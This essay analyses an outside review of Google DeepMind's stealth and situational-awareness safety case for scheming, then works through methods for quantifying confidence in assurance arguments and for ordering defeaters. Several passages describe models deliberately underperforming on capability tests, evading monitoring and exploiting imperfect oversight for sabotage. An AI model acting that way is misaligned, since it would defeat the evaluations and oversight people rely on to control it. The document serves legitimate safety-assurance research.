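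The appeal to expert opinion has a similar gap. One of the two main sources supports the claim that deliberate scheming needs some situational awareness, without specifying how much. The other also discusses alignment failures that need no situational awareness. Together, the sources give reasonable support to a claim about scheming, but not to one about every harm a misaligned model might cause.

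The worst gap concerns human oversight. The case includes the claim that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm" and labels the evidence for it "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found no worked examples or formal threat modelling in the paper, only a short passage about how oversight has worked in the past. The comparison with employees needs three further claims:

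- Ordinary oversight has been enough to prevent severe harm by insiders.
- The company will oversee AI agents at least as closely as it oversees people.
- AI agents resemble people in the ways that matter for oversight.

The paper establishes none of these, and Google DeepMind itself lists doubts about the second and third. Premise 1 needs the comparison, so the conclusion is unsupported even if every test result is correct. This doesn't show that oversight would fail.

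### Do accidents count against a claim about sabotage?

Barrett and colleagues offer two main counter-examples to the claim about human oversight. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The reviewers attribute both incidents to access to an important system and the failure of ordinary controls, and neither required anyone to hide anything.

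Knight Capital doesn't meet the reviewers' own standard for severe harm. Its loss was less than half of their $1 billion threshold, and they report no deaths or injuries. It would be a counter-example only if severe harm included smaller losses, which is possible because Google DeepMind never set a threshold.

The CrowdStrike case does meet the standard, so its relevance depends on what the claim means. Taken literally, the claim is that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm in any way, including by accident. The case refutes that if CrowdStrike's controls count as default oversight. Google DeepMind could reply that its own controls are stronger, but it would then have to describe them.

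The top-level claim says that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". It doesn't mention scheming, which weakens the more natural defence that the claim was only about deliberate harm. The reviewers understood that Google DeepMind chose the broad wording on purpose, because it assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. On that reading, accidents are relevant and CrowdStrike is a strong objection.

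If Google DeepMind narrows the claim to harm through scheming, as the reviewers recommend, accidents become weaker evidence against it. They are still relevant, because someone checking a software update can't see the motive behind it. If a harmful update can get through by accident, one could also get through on purpose. But we can't infer from a single accident how often a deliberate attempt would succeed.

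Suppose a company's checks catch 99% of harmful changes. If honest engineers make 1,000 harmful mistakes over several years, about 10 will get through, and those 10 will be reported in the news. A saboteur who tries once has a 1% chance of success. A saboteur who arouses suspicion may also lose access, whereas an engineer can correct a mistake and keep working. Stealth could therefore matter a great deal for sabotage even though it is irrelevant to accidents.

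The risk is higher if a saboteur gets many attempts. With 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. Google DeepMind had already acknowledged that AI agents may have more opportunities to cause harm than people. The CrowdStrike accident is most damaging to the narrower claim when combined with this concern, because it shows that controls are imperfect, and more opportunities might make small imperfections matter more for AI.

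A better counter-example, mentioned only briefly in an appendix, is the French bank Société Générale, which lost billions of euros after a trader deliberately hid unauthorised trades. The loss was well above the reviewers' threshold. The reviewers say the case did not involve top human-level covert behaviour, but they don't argue for this, and Google DeepMind could reply that anyone who deceives a large bank for months is unusually skilled. It is hard to say who is right because the paper doesn't define top human-level stealth precisely.

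### Three counter-cases

Barrett and colleagues developed three counter-cases, arguing that Google DeepMind has not justified its conclusion. Despite their name, the counter-cases leave open whether the model is dangerous, so they are best understood as large undercutting defeaters.

The first argument is against the use of test results. It has six parts, any one of which would be sufficient if it were strong enough. The part about coverage is convincing. Nine of the eleven awareness tests check for essentially the same ability, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests instead of eleven. They also think only two of the five stealth tests give the inability case meaningful support.

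The reviewers' point about deliberate underperformance is also convincing, particularly for situational awareness. A model that recognises a test of situational awareness already has some of the awareness the test measures, and could hide it by failing. Google DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but, according to the reviewers, did nothing to rule it out.

The reviewers also say that a system capable of severe harm typically needs a failure probability of around one in a billion, which testing alone cannot demonstrate. They are right about testing, since showing with 95% confidence that the probability is below one in a billion would take about three billion independent trials without a failure. But the argument proves less than it seems to, because the reviewers do not derive this target for the deployment in question, and whether a model has a capability is a different question from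 how often a component fails. Their complaint that the case relies almost entirely on one type of evidence is stronger.

The second counter-case challenges the reliance on human oversight. It develops several of Google DeepMind's own doubts and adds that the paper does not specify who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can intervene or who can shut the model down. It also notes that human reviewers get tired, work under time pressure and can come to trust automated systems too much. This is the most damaging of the three counter-cases because it challenges a premise the argument needs.

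The third counter-case is that tests of a product are never enough. A developer also needs evidence about its processes and its organisation, including how it controls changes to the model, protects its testing software, makes decisions and trains its staff. This is the weakest counter-case against the inability claim, because a model that really lacked a dangerous capability would not gain it from the company's poor safety culture. But the point about controlling changes is important, because a result for one version of a model may not hold for the next. The counter-case is also a strong objection to treating the paper as sufficient grounds for deployment.

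### What the reviewers learned about reviewing

Barrett and colleagues describe the results of one exercise as "not directly useful". In it, two members of the team weighed the test results by asking how much more likely they would be if the model lacked a capability than if the model had it. For both stealth and awareness, they found moderate support for the claim that the model did poorly on these tests, but weak support for the claim that it lacked the capability that would matter in deployment.

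The team gave no numerical estimates in its main findings because the probabilities were too subjective, the tests overlapped, and the main dispute was about whether the tests resembled deployment. It still thought the exercise was worth trying if time permits, because it made the two members examine the evidence from several angles. That is a modest recommendation for a technique from Assurance 2.0, especially since one of the inventors of Assurance 2.0 co-wrote the review. The team did not assess overall confidence in the case because it saw little value in doing so while the case had open defeaters.

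The reviewers spent much of their time reconstructing things that the developer might have supplied, such as a system model and an analysis of routes to harm. With closer contact, they say, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents. Their recommendations to developers follow from this:

- State which decision the case supports, which version of the system it covers and where people will use it.
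- Supply the system model, the hazard analysis and the details of the tests, including any measures against deliberate underperformance.
- Estimate the risk from each unresolved doubt and explain why it is acceptable.
- Say how long the case is valid and what changes would invalidate it.
- Give trusted reviewers controlled access to confidential material and, where possible, let them run tests themselves.
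- Respond to objections over several rounds.

They also recommend that a case supporting a deployment decision name the company as its author, not individual employees, because the company bears the responsibility and its staff may then find criticism easier to take. Their main advice to reviewers is to work out the routes to harm themselves before reading the developer's analysis, so that the analysis doesn't limit their thinking.

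These recommendations are sensible, but they come from one review of one case, by a team with little access. The review does not show how much better a well-informed team would have done. Speed is also a problem, because the paper's conclusion was expected to hold for immediate successors within four months, whereas the review took three months and appeared 11 months after the paper. A developer that waited for this kind of review before each release would need to start it much earlier.

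The reviewers may have been unfair to judge the case by the standards for a deployment decision, because they could not tell whether it had supported one or was only research. The documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, which suggests it had some practical role. But the September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes its capability levels for misalignment as exploratory and illustrative, and sets no explicit risk acceptance criteria for them. If the case was only research, many of the objections describe what it would need before anyone could rely on it. The reviewers acknowledge this when they attribute its gaps to the state of the field.

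### Google DeepMind's response and its 2026 models

Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply to the review. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026), which covers two years of its safety team's work, does not mention the review. The team still uses the tests of stealth and situational awareness, including in its assessment of Gemini 3 Pro. It now presents them as a way to estimate what a model could do without monitoring, and whether it could evade monitoring on tasks that need difficult reasoning.

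Some of the work Shah and Farquhar describe does address the reviewers' concerns. The team has helped build monitoring into AI agents the company uses internally, and has tested whether models tend to commit sabotage when they have the opportunity. The sabotage tests deal with tendency as well as capability, which the reviewers had noted but not followed up. We can't infer that the review caused any of this work, since the company had its own reasons to do it. Shah and Farquhar also concede that evaluations robust enough to catch a deceptive model seem very hard to build.

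The company's policy has also changed. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* includes a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness. Tracked levels cover less severe risks and carry lighter obligations. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* web page dates this version to 17 April 2026, six days before the date on the review. The company may have seen a draft of the review by then, but nothing in the public record connects the review to the policy change.

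Google DeepMind does not seem to have published a comparable safety case for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model. The commentary *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* criticizes the company for giving only a quick summary of its safety tests. In that summary, the company reported gains on machine-learning research and misalignment but judged the model too inconsistent to reach the relevant level.

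Gemini 4 Argon, the company's flagship model of October 2026, received far more attention. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a long chapter on loss of control, with threat models, an assessment of alignment and a "holistic assessment" of the risks. The holistic assessment has sections on its scope, main findings and key assumptions. The reviewers had asked for an explicit scope, and the assumptions may partly serve as side-claims. But the assessment has no section on defeaters or residual doubts, and Google does not present it as a structured safety case.

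Google would also struggle to make the 2025 argument for this model. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes the report as saying that the company "cannot rule out" that the model, without safeguards, is approaching the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. That level may differ from the one in the 2025 case, but Google can hardly base its case on the model lacking capabilities it cannot rule out. The report relies more on monitoring and other safeguards.

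thezvi worries that holistic assessments work well in a company with a strong safety culture and fail completely in one that only wants to look safe. The 2025 case had many faults, but it committed Google DeepMind to the premise that a model needs both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm. Outsiders could examine that premise and say what was wrong with it. An overall judgement that the risk is acceptable is much harder to challenge unless the company also publishes the steps that led to it.

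## Whether answering a doubt adds confidence

Suppose Google DeepMind had refuted all 20 defeaters that its outside reviewers listed. Those doubts would no longer leave the top-level claim unsupported. But should we then trust the case more than if nobody had raised them, or just as much?

In 2025 Barrett and colleagues left open whether answering a doubt adds confidence in a safety argument. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* describes two answers. On the "deductive" view, refuting a defeater restores the confidence the argument had before anyone raised the doubt. On the "defeasible" view, finding and answering the doubt also adds some confidence.

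The three-valued rules of Assurance 2.0 fit the deductive view, since Bloomfield and Rushby assess a claim with a refuted defeater as if the defeater were absent. But a claim can be true under these rules both before a doubt is raised and after it is answered, and still have become more credible, so we need a finer measure to tell whether answering the doubt added confidence.

### Counting answered doubts

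Goodenough and colleagues, who take the defeasible view, proposed measuring confidence with a count called a Baconian probability. It has the form x|y, where y is the number of defeaters in the argument and x is the number that the developer has resolved. A score of 3|4 means that three of the four defeaters have been resolved, not that the claim has a 75% chance of being true. Confidence grows as developers list and resolve reasons for doubt, but the definition has no rule for how much it grows.

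A case at 12|12 shows that somebody looked for doubts, which a case at 0|0 does not. But treating the count as a score causes problems.

Suppose a case stands at 3|4, and the unresolved defeater is that the model may have failed its tests on purpose. The team then adds ten trivial defeaters, such as a misspelling of the model's name in the test report, and refutes them all. The case now stands at 13|14, and the share of resolved defeaters has risen from 75% to 93%, but the serious doubt is still unresolved. If a diligent reviewer had instead found a second serious doubt, the count would have looked worse, at 3|5.

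A defender could fairly reply that nobody should turn the count into a percentage, but then we can't say whether 13|14 is better than 3|4. The team could weight each defeater, but someone would have to decide how likely each one is and how much it matters, and then we may as well use ordinary probabilities.

### Why both views can be right

Let A be a safety claim and D a defeater. Suppose that A has a probability of 0.9 if D is false and 0.2 if D is true, and that D has a probability of 0.3. Someone who takes D seriously but hasn't investigated it should then have a confidence in A of

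0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

If the developer refutes D, this person's confidence rises to 0.9. The defeasible view is right about them.

Someone who had never thought of D would start at 0.9, because they were unknowingly assuming that D was false. They drop to 0.69 when they hear about D and return to 0.9 when the developer refutes it. The deductive view is right about this person. Both people end up at 0.9, and the two views differ only about what their confidence was at the start. The second person has still gained something, because their 0.9 now rests on evidence rather than an unexamined assumption.

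The numbers are invented, but some consequences of the calculation don't depend on them. One is that refuting a far-fetched defeater adds almost no confidence. If D had a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.3, refuting it would raise confidence only from 0.8993 to 0.9.

A good answer can also leave someone less confident than they were at the start, because refutations are rarely certain. If there is still a 5% chance that D is true after the investigation, confidence in A is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.865, so someone who began at 0.9 should now be slightly less confident.

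A developer also cannot expect that investigating D will raise confidence on average. The investigation has a 70% chance of raising confidence to 0.9 and a 30% chance of lowering it to 0.2, and the weighted average is the original 0.69. A company that commissions a search for defeaters to make its case look stronger is assuming that the defeaters will turn out to be false.

I think the best argument that answering a doubt can raise our confidence above 0.9 rests on the search for doubts rather than on any individual answer.

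 The remaining 10% of doubt covers faults that nobody has named. Suppose a thorough search would find a fatal fault half the time if there was one, and it finds none. Confidence then rises to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.95.

The developer adds confidence in the safety argument by looking hard in places where a fatal fault might be. Answering ten objections about spelling would add none, because those objections could not have revealed such a fault.

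### Two ways to calculate confidence in a whole argument

A safety case has many claims, so we also need a way to combine them. Bloomfield and Rushby proposed two methods, and Barrett and colleagues applied both to the seven-day plan for taking a model offline.

Confidence here means a person's degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that a claim is true. It is different from any probability in the claim itself. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster whose forecasts of sunshine are right 19 times out of 20. If the forecaster predicts sun tomorrow, the claim is that tomorrow will be sunny, and our confidence in that claim is 95%.

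Take a step with a side-claim W and subclaims S₁ to Sₙ. Both methods treat the parent claim C as true exactly when all of these are true:

P(C) = P(W and S₁ and … and Sₙ).

The product method assumes that the supporting claims are independent of one another, so that we can multiply:

P(C) = P(W) × P(S₁) × … × P(Sₙ).

Bloomfield and Rushby justify the multiplication differently. They argue that assessors judge each claim assuming the rest of the argument is true, so multiplying is correct even without independence. This justification holds only if assessors actually judge claims this way.

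The sum-of-doubts method is more cautious. Doubt in a claim is 1 minus confidence in it. C fails only if at least one supporting claim fails, and the probability that at least one of them fails cannot be greater than the sum of their separate doubts. So

P(C) ≥ 1 − (doubt in W + doubt in S₁ + … + doubt in Sₙ).

The inequality holds however the claims are related, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) point out in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* when they recommend it for correlated claims. Barrett and colleagues are therefore mistaken to list independence among the assumptions of this method too.

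The seven-day plan has seven elements. Six come from its three stages, each of which has one figure for how well the evidence supports the claim and another for its side-claim. The seventh is the side-claim that the stages follow one another without delay. All the figures are hypothetical.

| Part of the plan | Support from evidence | Side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection within 1 day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
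| Revision within 5 days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Shutdown within 1 day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| No delay between stages | None | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The product method gives

0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17.

For the other method, the seven doubts add up to

0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.5,

and 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. A probability can't be negative, so Barrett and colleagues round this up to 0.

The 0 is a lower bound that holds for any probability, so it does not show that the plan is bound to fail. The probability that all seven elements are true cannot exceed 0.6, the lowest figure among them. The inputs are therefore compatible with any confidence between 0 and 0.6, and the product method gives 0.17 by making an assumption about how the elements are related.

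### Why 95% overall needs 99.3% in each part

Barrett and colleagues then work backwards. They ask how confident someone would have to be in each of the seven elements, if equally confident in all of them, to reach 95% for the plan as a whole. Under the sum-of-doubts method,

7p − 6 = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9929.

Under the product method,

p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9927.

Both methods require about 99.3% confidence in each element. The plan allows 5% doubt in total, which is about 0.7% for each of its seven elements. The two methods give nearly the same answer here because the chance that two elements fail together is tiny when each is very unlikely to fail.

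Each element needs more confidence as the argument grows. With 100 elements, each would need about 99.95% for the whole argument to reach 95%. The seven-day plan is only a small fragment of a cyber safety case, and even 95% may be too low for a system that could do great harm.

Such figures may be attainable for a claim about what a test measured, but they are much harder to justify for a claim about what executives would do if they had to withdraw a profitable product. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the calculated confidence in a complete version of the case could easily fall to zero.

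A developer could instead weaken the claim, from saying that the model will always be offline within seven days to saying that it will be in at least 90% of cases. The developer can be more confident in the weaker claim, and the argument can then deal with the probability directly. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer this approach whenever the aim is to establish a number, but it requires evidence about frequencies, which hardly exists for novel AI-enabled attacks.

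### What refuting D1 and D2 does to the figures

Barrett and colleagues suppose that refuting D1, the objection about undetected attacks, would raise support for the detection claim from 0.6 to 0.85, and that refuting D2, the worry about managers under pressure, would raise support for the shutdown claim from 0.8 to 0.9. The last row and last column of the table extend their calculation.

| Defeaters refuted | Detection | Shutdown | Whole plan, product | Whole plan, sum of doubts |
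|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0 |
| D1 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0 |
| D2 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Both | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0 |

Refuting D1 adds 0.08 to confidence and refuting D2 adds 0.03. Barrett and colleagues use this difference to help rank the two defeaters. Under the sum-of-doubts method, confidence does not improve, because the doubts still add up to 1.15 even with both defeaters refuted.

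The table assumes that answering a doubt adds confidence, as Barrett and colleagues openly state, so it can't be evidence for that claim. They label the first row as the confidence "without considering defeaters". But if 0.6 is the confidence of someone who hasn't thought of D1, refuting D1 should bring them back to 0.6 and no higher. The rise to 0.85 makes sense only if the 0.6 already allows for the possibility that D1 is true.

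We can check whether it plausibly does. Elsewhere Barrett and colleagues give D1 a hypothetical probability of 0.75. If x is the support for the detection claim when D1 is true, then

0.25 × 0.85 + 0.75 × x = 0.6, so x ≈ 0.52.

Someone who accepts all three figures must therefore think monitoring is slightly more likely than not to catch every novel attack within a day, even though past attacks went unnoticed for weeks. That is possible if the developer's monitoring is much better than the earlier victims' was, but it needs an argument.

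The figures for D2 have a different flaw. D2 is a doubt about the side-claim that the drill represents real conditions, but the calculation leaves that side-claim at 0.7 and raises the support from the evidence instead. If refuting D2 raised the side-claim to 0.95, confidence in the plan would rise to 0.24, almost as much as refuting D1 would raise it.

Under Assurance 2.0, a claim is unsupported while a defeater beneath it is open, and Barrett and colleagues describe any probability attached to such a claim as meaningless. That includes the 0.25 while D2 is open. The middle rows are therefore best read as answers to "what if" questions, not as levels of confidence that anyone should hold.

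### Objections to the calculations

The product method assumes that the claims are independent, but the stages of the plan aren't. Barrett and colleagues point out that the same budget and people may serve all three. A company that neglects its monitoring has probably neglected its emergency protocol as well. Suppose two claims each have a confidence of 0.8, and a single cause determines whether both are true. The confidence in both together would then be 0.8, but multiplying would give 0.64.

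Both methods also treat every subclaim as necessary, but the plan can still succeed if one stage overruns and another finishes early. So the probability that all the subclaims are true is only a lower bound on the probability of the parent claim.

The most awkward objection to the product method is that it gives more thorough cases lower figures. Suppose a critic notices that nobody has checked whether reports of attacks reach the team at weekends. The developer investigates, finds good evidence that they do, and adds that claim to the case with a confidence of 0.95. Confidence in the plan then falls from 0.174 to 0.165, even though the developer has answered a reasonable doubt and improved the case.

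Conversely, if the developer deleted the whole branch about revising the safety case, confidence would rise from 0.17 to 0.22. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that removing any branch raises confidence. They reply that the step would be invalid without the branch, so the logical assessment, which comes first, would reveal the omission. That is a good reply for claims that somebody has already written down, but it doesn't help with the weekend reports. A developer who never thinks of them keeps the higher figure, and the argument looks complete until a critic notices what is missing.

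Assessors may also adjust a figure by hand, for example to give credit for taking many small, well-justified steps. Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are ad hoc and subjective, and want developers to constrain or at least justify them. In a company that hopes to release the model, most of the adjustments would probably favor release.

### Comparisons instead of verdicts

Bloomfield and Rushby mainly reply that critics expect too much of the numbers, whose absolute values "carry little significance". The numbers are meant for comparing different arguments for the same system, or different parts of one argument, and for deciding where more work would help most. Barrett and colleagues agree.

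This reply works when the argument's structure stays the same and one input changes, as in the comparison of D1 with D2. It works less well for two arguments of different lengths, since the shorter one may rate higher merely because it is shorter.

Bloomfield and Rushby seem to have come round to a similar view. In August 2025 they withdrew their general recommendation of both methods, and in December they published a replacement that depends on why an argument has several subclaims. Bloomfield and Rushby now distinguish, among others, these cases:

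- The subclaims support the same conclusion in different ways, as when engineers both test some software and analyse its code. If the two are independent, we multiply the doubts. With 95% confidence from testing and 90% from analysis, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5%, so confidence is 99.5%.
- The subclaims cover separate parts of the problem, such as different hazards. We then take an average, weighted by how much of the risk belongs to each part.
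- The subclaims describe stages that must all succeed. Here the older methods are still appropriate, and the seven-day plan is their example.

In the first case, extra support raises confidence instead of lowering it, which suggests a better way to answer D1. Suppose the developer monitors criminals' chat groups and also receives intelligence from other companies, and that each source alone would justify a confidence of 0.6 in detection within a day. Together they would justify 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, close to the 0.85 that Barrett and colleagues assumed. The gain would come from the new evidence, not from answering an objection. It also depends on the sources missing different attacks. If both missed the same ones, confidence would stay at 0.6.

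The new method doesn't determine how much confidence refuting a defeater should add, because assessors must resolve all defeaters before they start calculating. But it treats doubt as a set of possible scenarios in which the claim is false, each with its own probability, and confidence grows by the probability of the scenarios that the developer rules out. By that reasoning, refuting trivial defeaters adds almost no confidence, however many the developer refutes.

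It is too early to say how well Bloomfield and Rushby's method works. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 earlier proposals for calculating confidence and found that small changes to the inventors' own examples could produce implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that their method avoids these problems, but they are assessing their own work.

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) uses subjective logic, which records belief, disbelief and uncertainty separately instead of combining them into one number. This would help with defeaters, because a single figure of 0.5 could mean either that the evidence is evenly balanced or that nobody has looked for any. However, assessors who already struggle to justify one figure would have to supply several.

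### What practitioners do

Both numbers and words can mislead decision-makers. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion understood "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the failure. They also recall that before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious concerns about how the shuttle's seals would behave in the cold.

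For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, researchers at the University of Victoria interviewed 19 people who had worked on assurance cases for real systems. The interviewees most often used peer review, defeaters and checklists. They preferred qualitative methods and had concerns about quantitative ones. The obstacles they mentioned to assessing confidence by any method included the extra work, poor guidance, subjective results that are hard to interpret, and doubts about whether the methods can be trusted.

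The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks, so we can't infer how common these opinions are among practitioners. They also studied what people use and trust, not whether either kind of method is better at identifying systems that turn out to be unsafe. Still, the study is some evidence that engineers find defeaters useful without attaching a number to them.

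## Which defeaters to resolve first

In 2025, Barrett and colleagues argued that when some defeaters turn out to be true, the order in which a team addresses them affects how much work it wastes and how long people are exposed to harm. If every doubt turned out to be groundless, the order wouldn't matter. Under Assurance 2.0, the top-level claim stays unsupported until the developer has dealt with every defeater, so the total work would be the same in any order.

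Suppose a team spends five months refuting nine defeaters, then discovers in the sixth month that a tenth is true and the team can't fix the problem. Starting with the tenth would have saved five months. Very early in their review of Google DeepMind's scheming case, Barrett and colleagues noticed some grounds for rejecting it.

A large change to the argument can also make earlier work useless. The RobotCorp team plans to delete its inability argument, which has 11 of the 18 defeaters in its register. Any weeks spent on better capability tests to refute those defeaters would have been wasted. Barrett and colleagues point out that many of the defeaters in their study would be fatal to a case that relied on inability alone, but matter less to one that relies mainly on control. A team should therefore decide which argument it is making before it answers objections to the details.

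Once a developer has released a model, people are exposed to the risk while the team investigates a new doubt. The doubt may be a reason to take the model offline, and the sooner the team confirms the doubt, the less harm the model can do.

### The three-step rule

Barrett and colleagues propose the following order:

1. Start with defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument, for example by challenging a reasoning step.
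2. Then take those that would force the widest changes to the argument or the system if they were true.
3. Give each remaining defeater a score, and work down from the highest.

The score is

(w₁ × probability + w₂ × impact) / (w₃ × effort).

Probability is the chance that an investigation will sustain the defeater. Impact is how much confidence in the top-level claim would rise if the team refuted the defeater. Effort is the team's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the work needed to resolve the defeater. The team chooses the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ in advance.

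The worked example compares D1, the objection that novel attacks have gone undetected for weeks, with D2, the worry that managers under pressure won't follow the shutdown protocol. All the inputs are hypothetical.

| | D1 | D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Impact | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Effort | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Possible change if true | Make the model less able to cause novel attacks, then collect new evidence | Have an independent authority oversee shutdown decisions |

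Barrett and colleagues judge that neither defeater affects a reasoning step and that neither change would be much harder than the other, so they go straight to step 3. With all the weights set to 1, the scores are

D1: (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38

D2: (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85

and D1 comes first.

The impacts are slightly too high because Barrett and colleagues subtracted figures they had already rounded. Without rounding, the impacts are about 0.07 and 0.02, and the scores fall to 1.37 and 0.84 but stay in the same order.

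A more serious problem is that their tables seem inconsistent about what D2 attacks. The impact calculation counts it as a doubt about the evidence, but the ranking lists it as an attack on the side-claim that the drill represents real conditions. If that side-claim is false, a successful drill doesn't show that an emergency shutdown would succeed. D2 then arguably threatens the logic of the argument, so under step 1 it should come before D1, whatever their scores.

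Step 1 is also too strict. Suppose a reviewer's doubt about a reasoning step has a 1% chance of being true and would take an effort of 1 to settle. The rule puts this doubt ahead of D1, which is 75 times as likely to be true and takes less work. Starting with the logic is still usually sensible, mainly because a team can often check a reasoning step in an afternoon, whereas a doubt about evidence may require new tests.

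### Problems with the score

D1 is more likely than D2, has more impact and takes less effort, so it would rank above D2 under any positive weights, and the example doesn't test the formula.

A harder test is a defeater that is almost certainly true and doesn't matter. Suppose a critic says that the developer's report gives the wrong date for a planning meeting, and that checking would mean going through months of old emails. The probability is 0.95, the impact is 0 and the effort is 0.6. The score is

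0.95 / 0.6 = 1.58,

so the team should check the date of the meeting before it investigates whether its monitoring works.

Barrett and colleagues note that the impacts in their example are about ten times smaller than the probabilities, and advise teams to check how the ranking changes with different weights. A weight of about 3 on impact would rank D1 first again. But if the effort for the emails were only 0.1, the weight would have to be nearly 70. The problem is that the formula adds probability to impact, so a high probability can make up for having no impact.

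Raising w₃, the weight on effort, doesn't change the order either, because doubling it halves every score. It therefore doesn't help in the case Barrett and colleagues suggest adjusting the weights for, where a team with few resources may care more about effort.

The formula also gives a higher score to defeaters that are more likely to be true. But impact is the gain in confidence from refuting a defeater, and the team can't get that gain if the defeater is true. For D1, the expected gain is only 0.25 × 0.07, or about 0.02.

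One way to make the formula consistent is to rank defeaters by the chance of refuting them, multiplied by impact and divided by effort. This suits a team that wants to raise confidence quickly. A team that wants to find out quickly whether its case will fail should instead rank them by the chance that they are true and fatal, divided by effort. I think the second rule is much better, because a developer who hopes to release a model already has a motive to start with the doubts it expects to refute, and the first rule would rank those doubts higher.

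### How to find a fatal flaw soonest

Engineers have long studied how to find a flaw quickly. Suppose a machine works only if all its parts work, and an inspector stops at the first broken part. If the parts fail independently, the best order is by the ratio of failure probability to inspection cost, highest first, according to Ünlüyurt's (2025) review, *Sequential testing problem*.

We can see why by comparing two neighbouring tests, A and B, with probabilities p and q of finding a flaw and costs a and b. If A comes first, the inspector always pays a, and pays b only if A finds nothing. The expected cost is

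a + (1 − p)b.

If B comes first, it is

b + (1 − q)a.

Starting with A is better when a + b − pb is less than a + b − qa, which means p/a is greater than q/b. Swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order lowers the expected cost, so the best list runs from the highest ratio to the lowest.

Now apply this to D1 and D2, assuming for the moment that either would be fatal. With D1 first, the expected effort is

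0.6 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.80.

With D2 first, it is

0.8 + 0.35 × 0.6 = 1.01.

If an effort of 0.1 represents one week of work, starting with D1 saves about two weeks on average. The order makes no difference if both defeaters are false, but the chance of that is only about 9% (0.25 × 0.35).

An unlikely defeater should sometimes come first. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the testers used an earlier version of the model, and that checking takes an effort of 0.1. The ratio is 0.2 / 0.1 = 2, compared with 1.25 for D1 and 0.81 for D2. Checking the version first brings the expected effort down to

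0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.74,

whereas leaving it until last would give 0.81.

The probability in this rule has to be the chance that a defeater is true and would make the developer give up the argument or withhold the model. For the wrongly dated meeting, that chance is practically zero. If we used only the chance that the objection is true, this rule would also put the meeting ahead of D1.

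The same correction can reverse the order of D1 and D2. A developer can buy better monitoring, but may find it much harder to make its own executives give up revenue. Suppose that D1, if true, has a 20% chance of being impossible to fix in time, and that D2 has a 60% chance. The ratios are then

D1: 0.75 × 0.2 / 0.6 = 0.25

D2: 0.65 × 0.6 / 0.8 ≈ 0.49

and the team should start with D2. These figures are invented, but a team that has estimated how likely each defeater is to be true should also estimate how likely it is to be able to fix the problem.

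A team can also skip spending weeks confirming a defeater that everyone already expects to be true if the repair takes little work. The developer should make the repair and then investigate whether the doubt still applies.

### Defeaters that depend on each other

Both the scoring formula and the ratio rule treat defeaters as independent. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and describe several ways defeaters might be connected. One defeater may be more likely to be true if another is. A single test may provide evidence about both. If one is true, fixing it may change the system so much that the other no longer applies. Some defeaters may make sense only as a group.

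With only two defeaters, the comparison above holds even if their probabilities are linked. The expected effort depends on how likely the team is to need a second investigation, which depends only on the defeater it investigates first.

The connection does matter with three. Suppose A and B each have a 50% chance of being fatal, C has a 40% chance, and each takes an effort of 1. The ratio rule gives the order A, B, C. But suppose A and B usually have the same cause, so that B has only a 10% chance of being true once the team has refuted A. The expected effort in that order is

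1 + 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.95.

If the team investigates C before B, it is

1 + 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.80.

A team can get most of this benefit by revising its probabilities after each result instead of following a fixed list. When it refutes A, it should move any other doubts that have become less likely down the list.

The ratio rule still gives the best order under some kinds of dependence. *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* (2013) derives it for a broken system with exactly one faulty component, where clearing one component makes each of the others more likely to be faulty.

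In general, though, Ünlüyurt reports that finding the best order for dependent tests is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast for every large case. One known method has an expected cost of at most four times the minimum. RobotCorp's eighteen defeaters have 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible subsets, which a computer can easily go through. But the team would have to estimate how likely it is that all the defeaters in each subset are false, and nobody can do that.

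If one exercise would help settle five defeaters, the team should treat them as a single item and estimate the effort the exercise would take and the chance that at least one of the five is fatal. RobotCorp's register has a good candidate for this grouping, because two of the important claims in its inability argument rest on the same kind of test.

### Ranking by severity of harm

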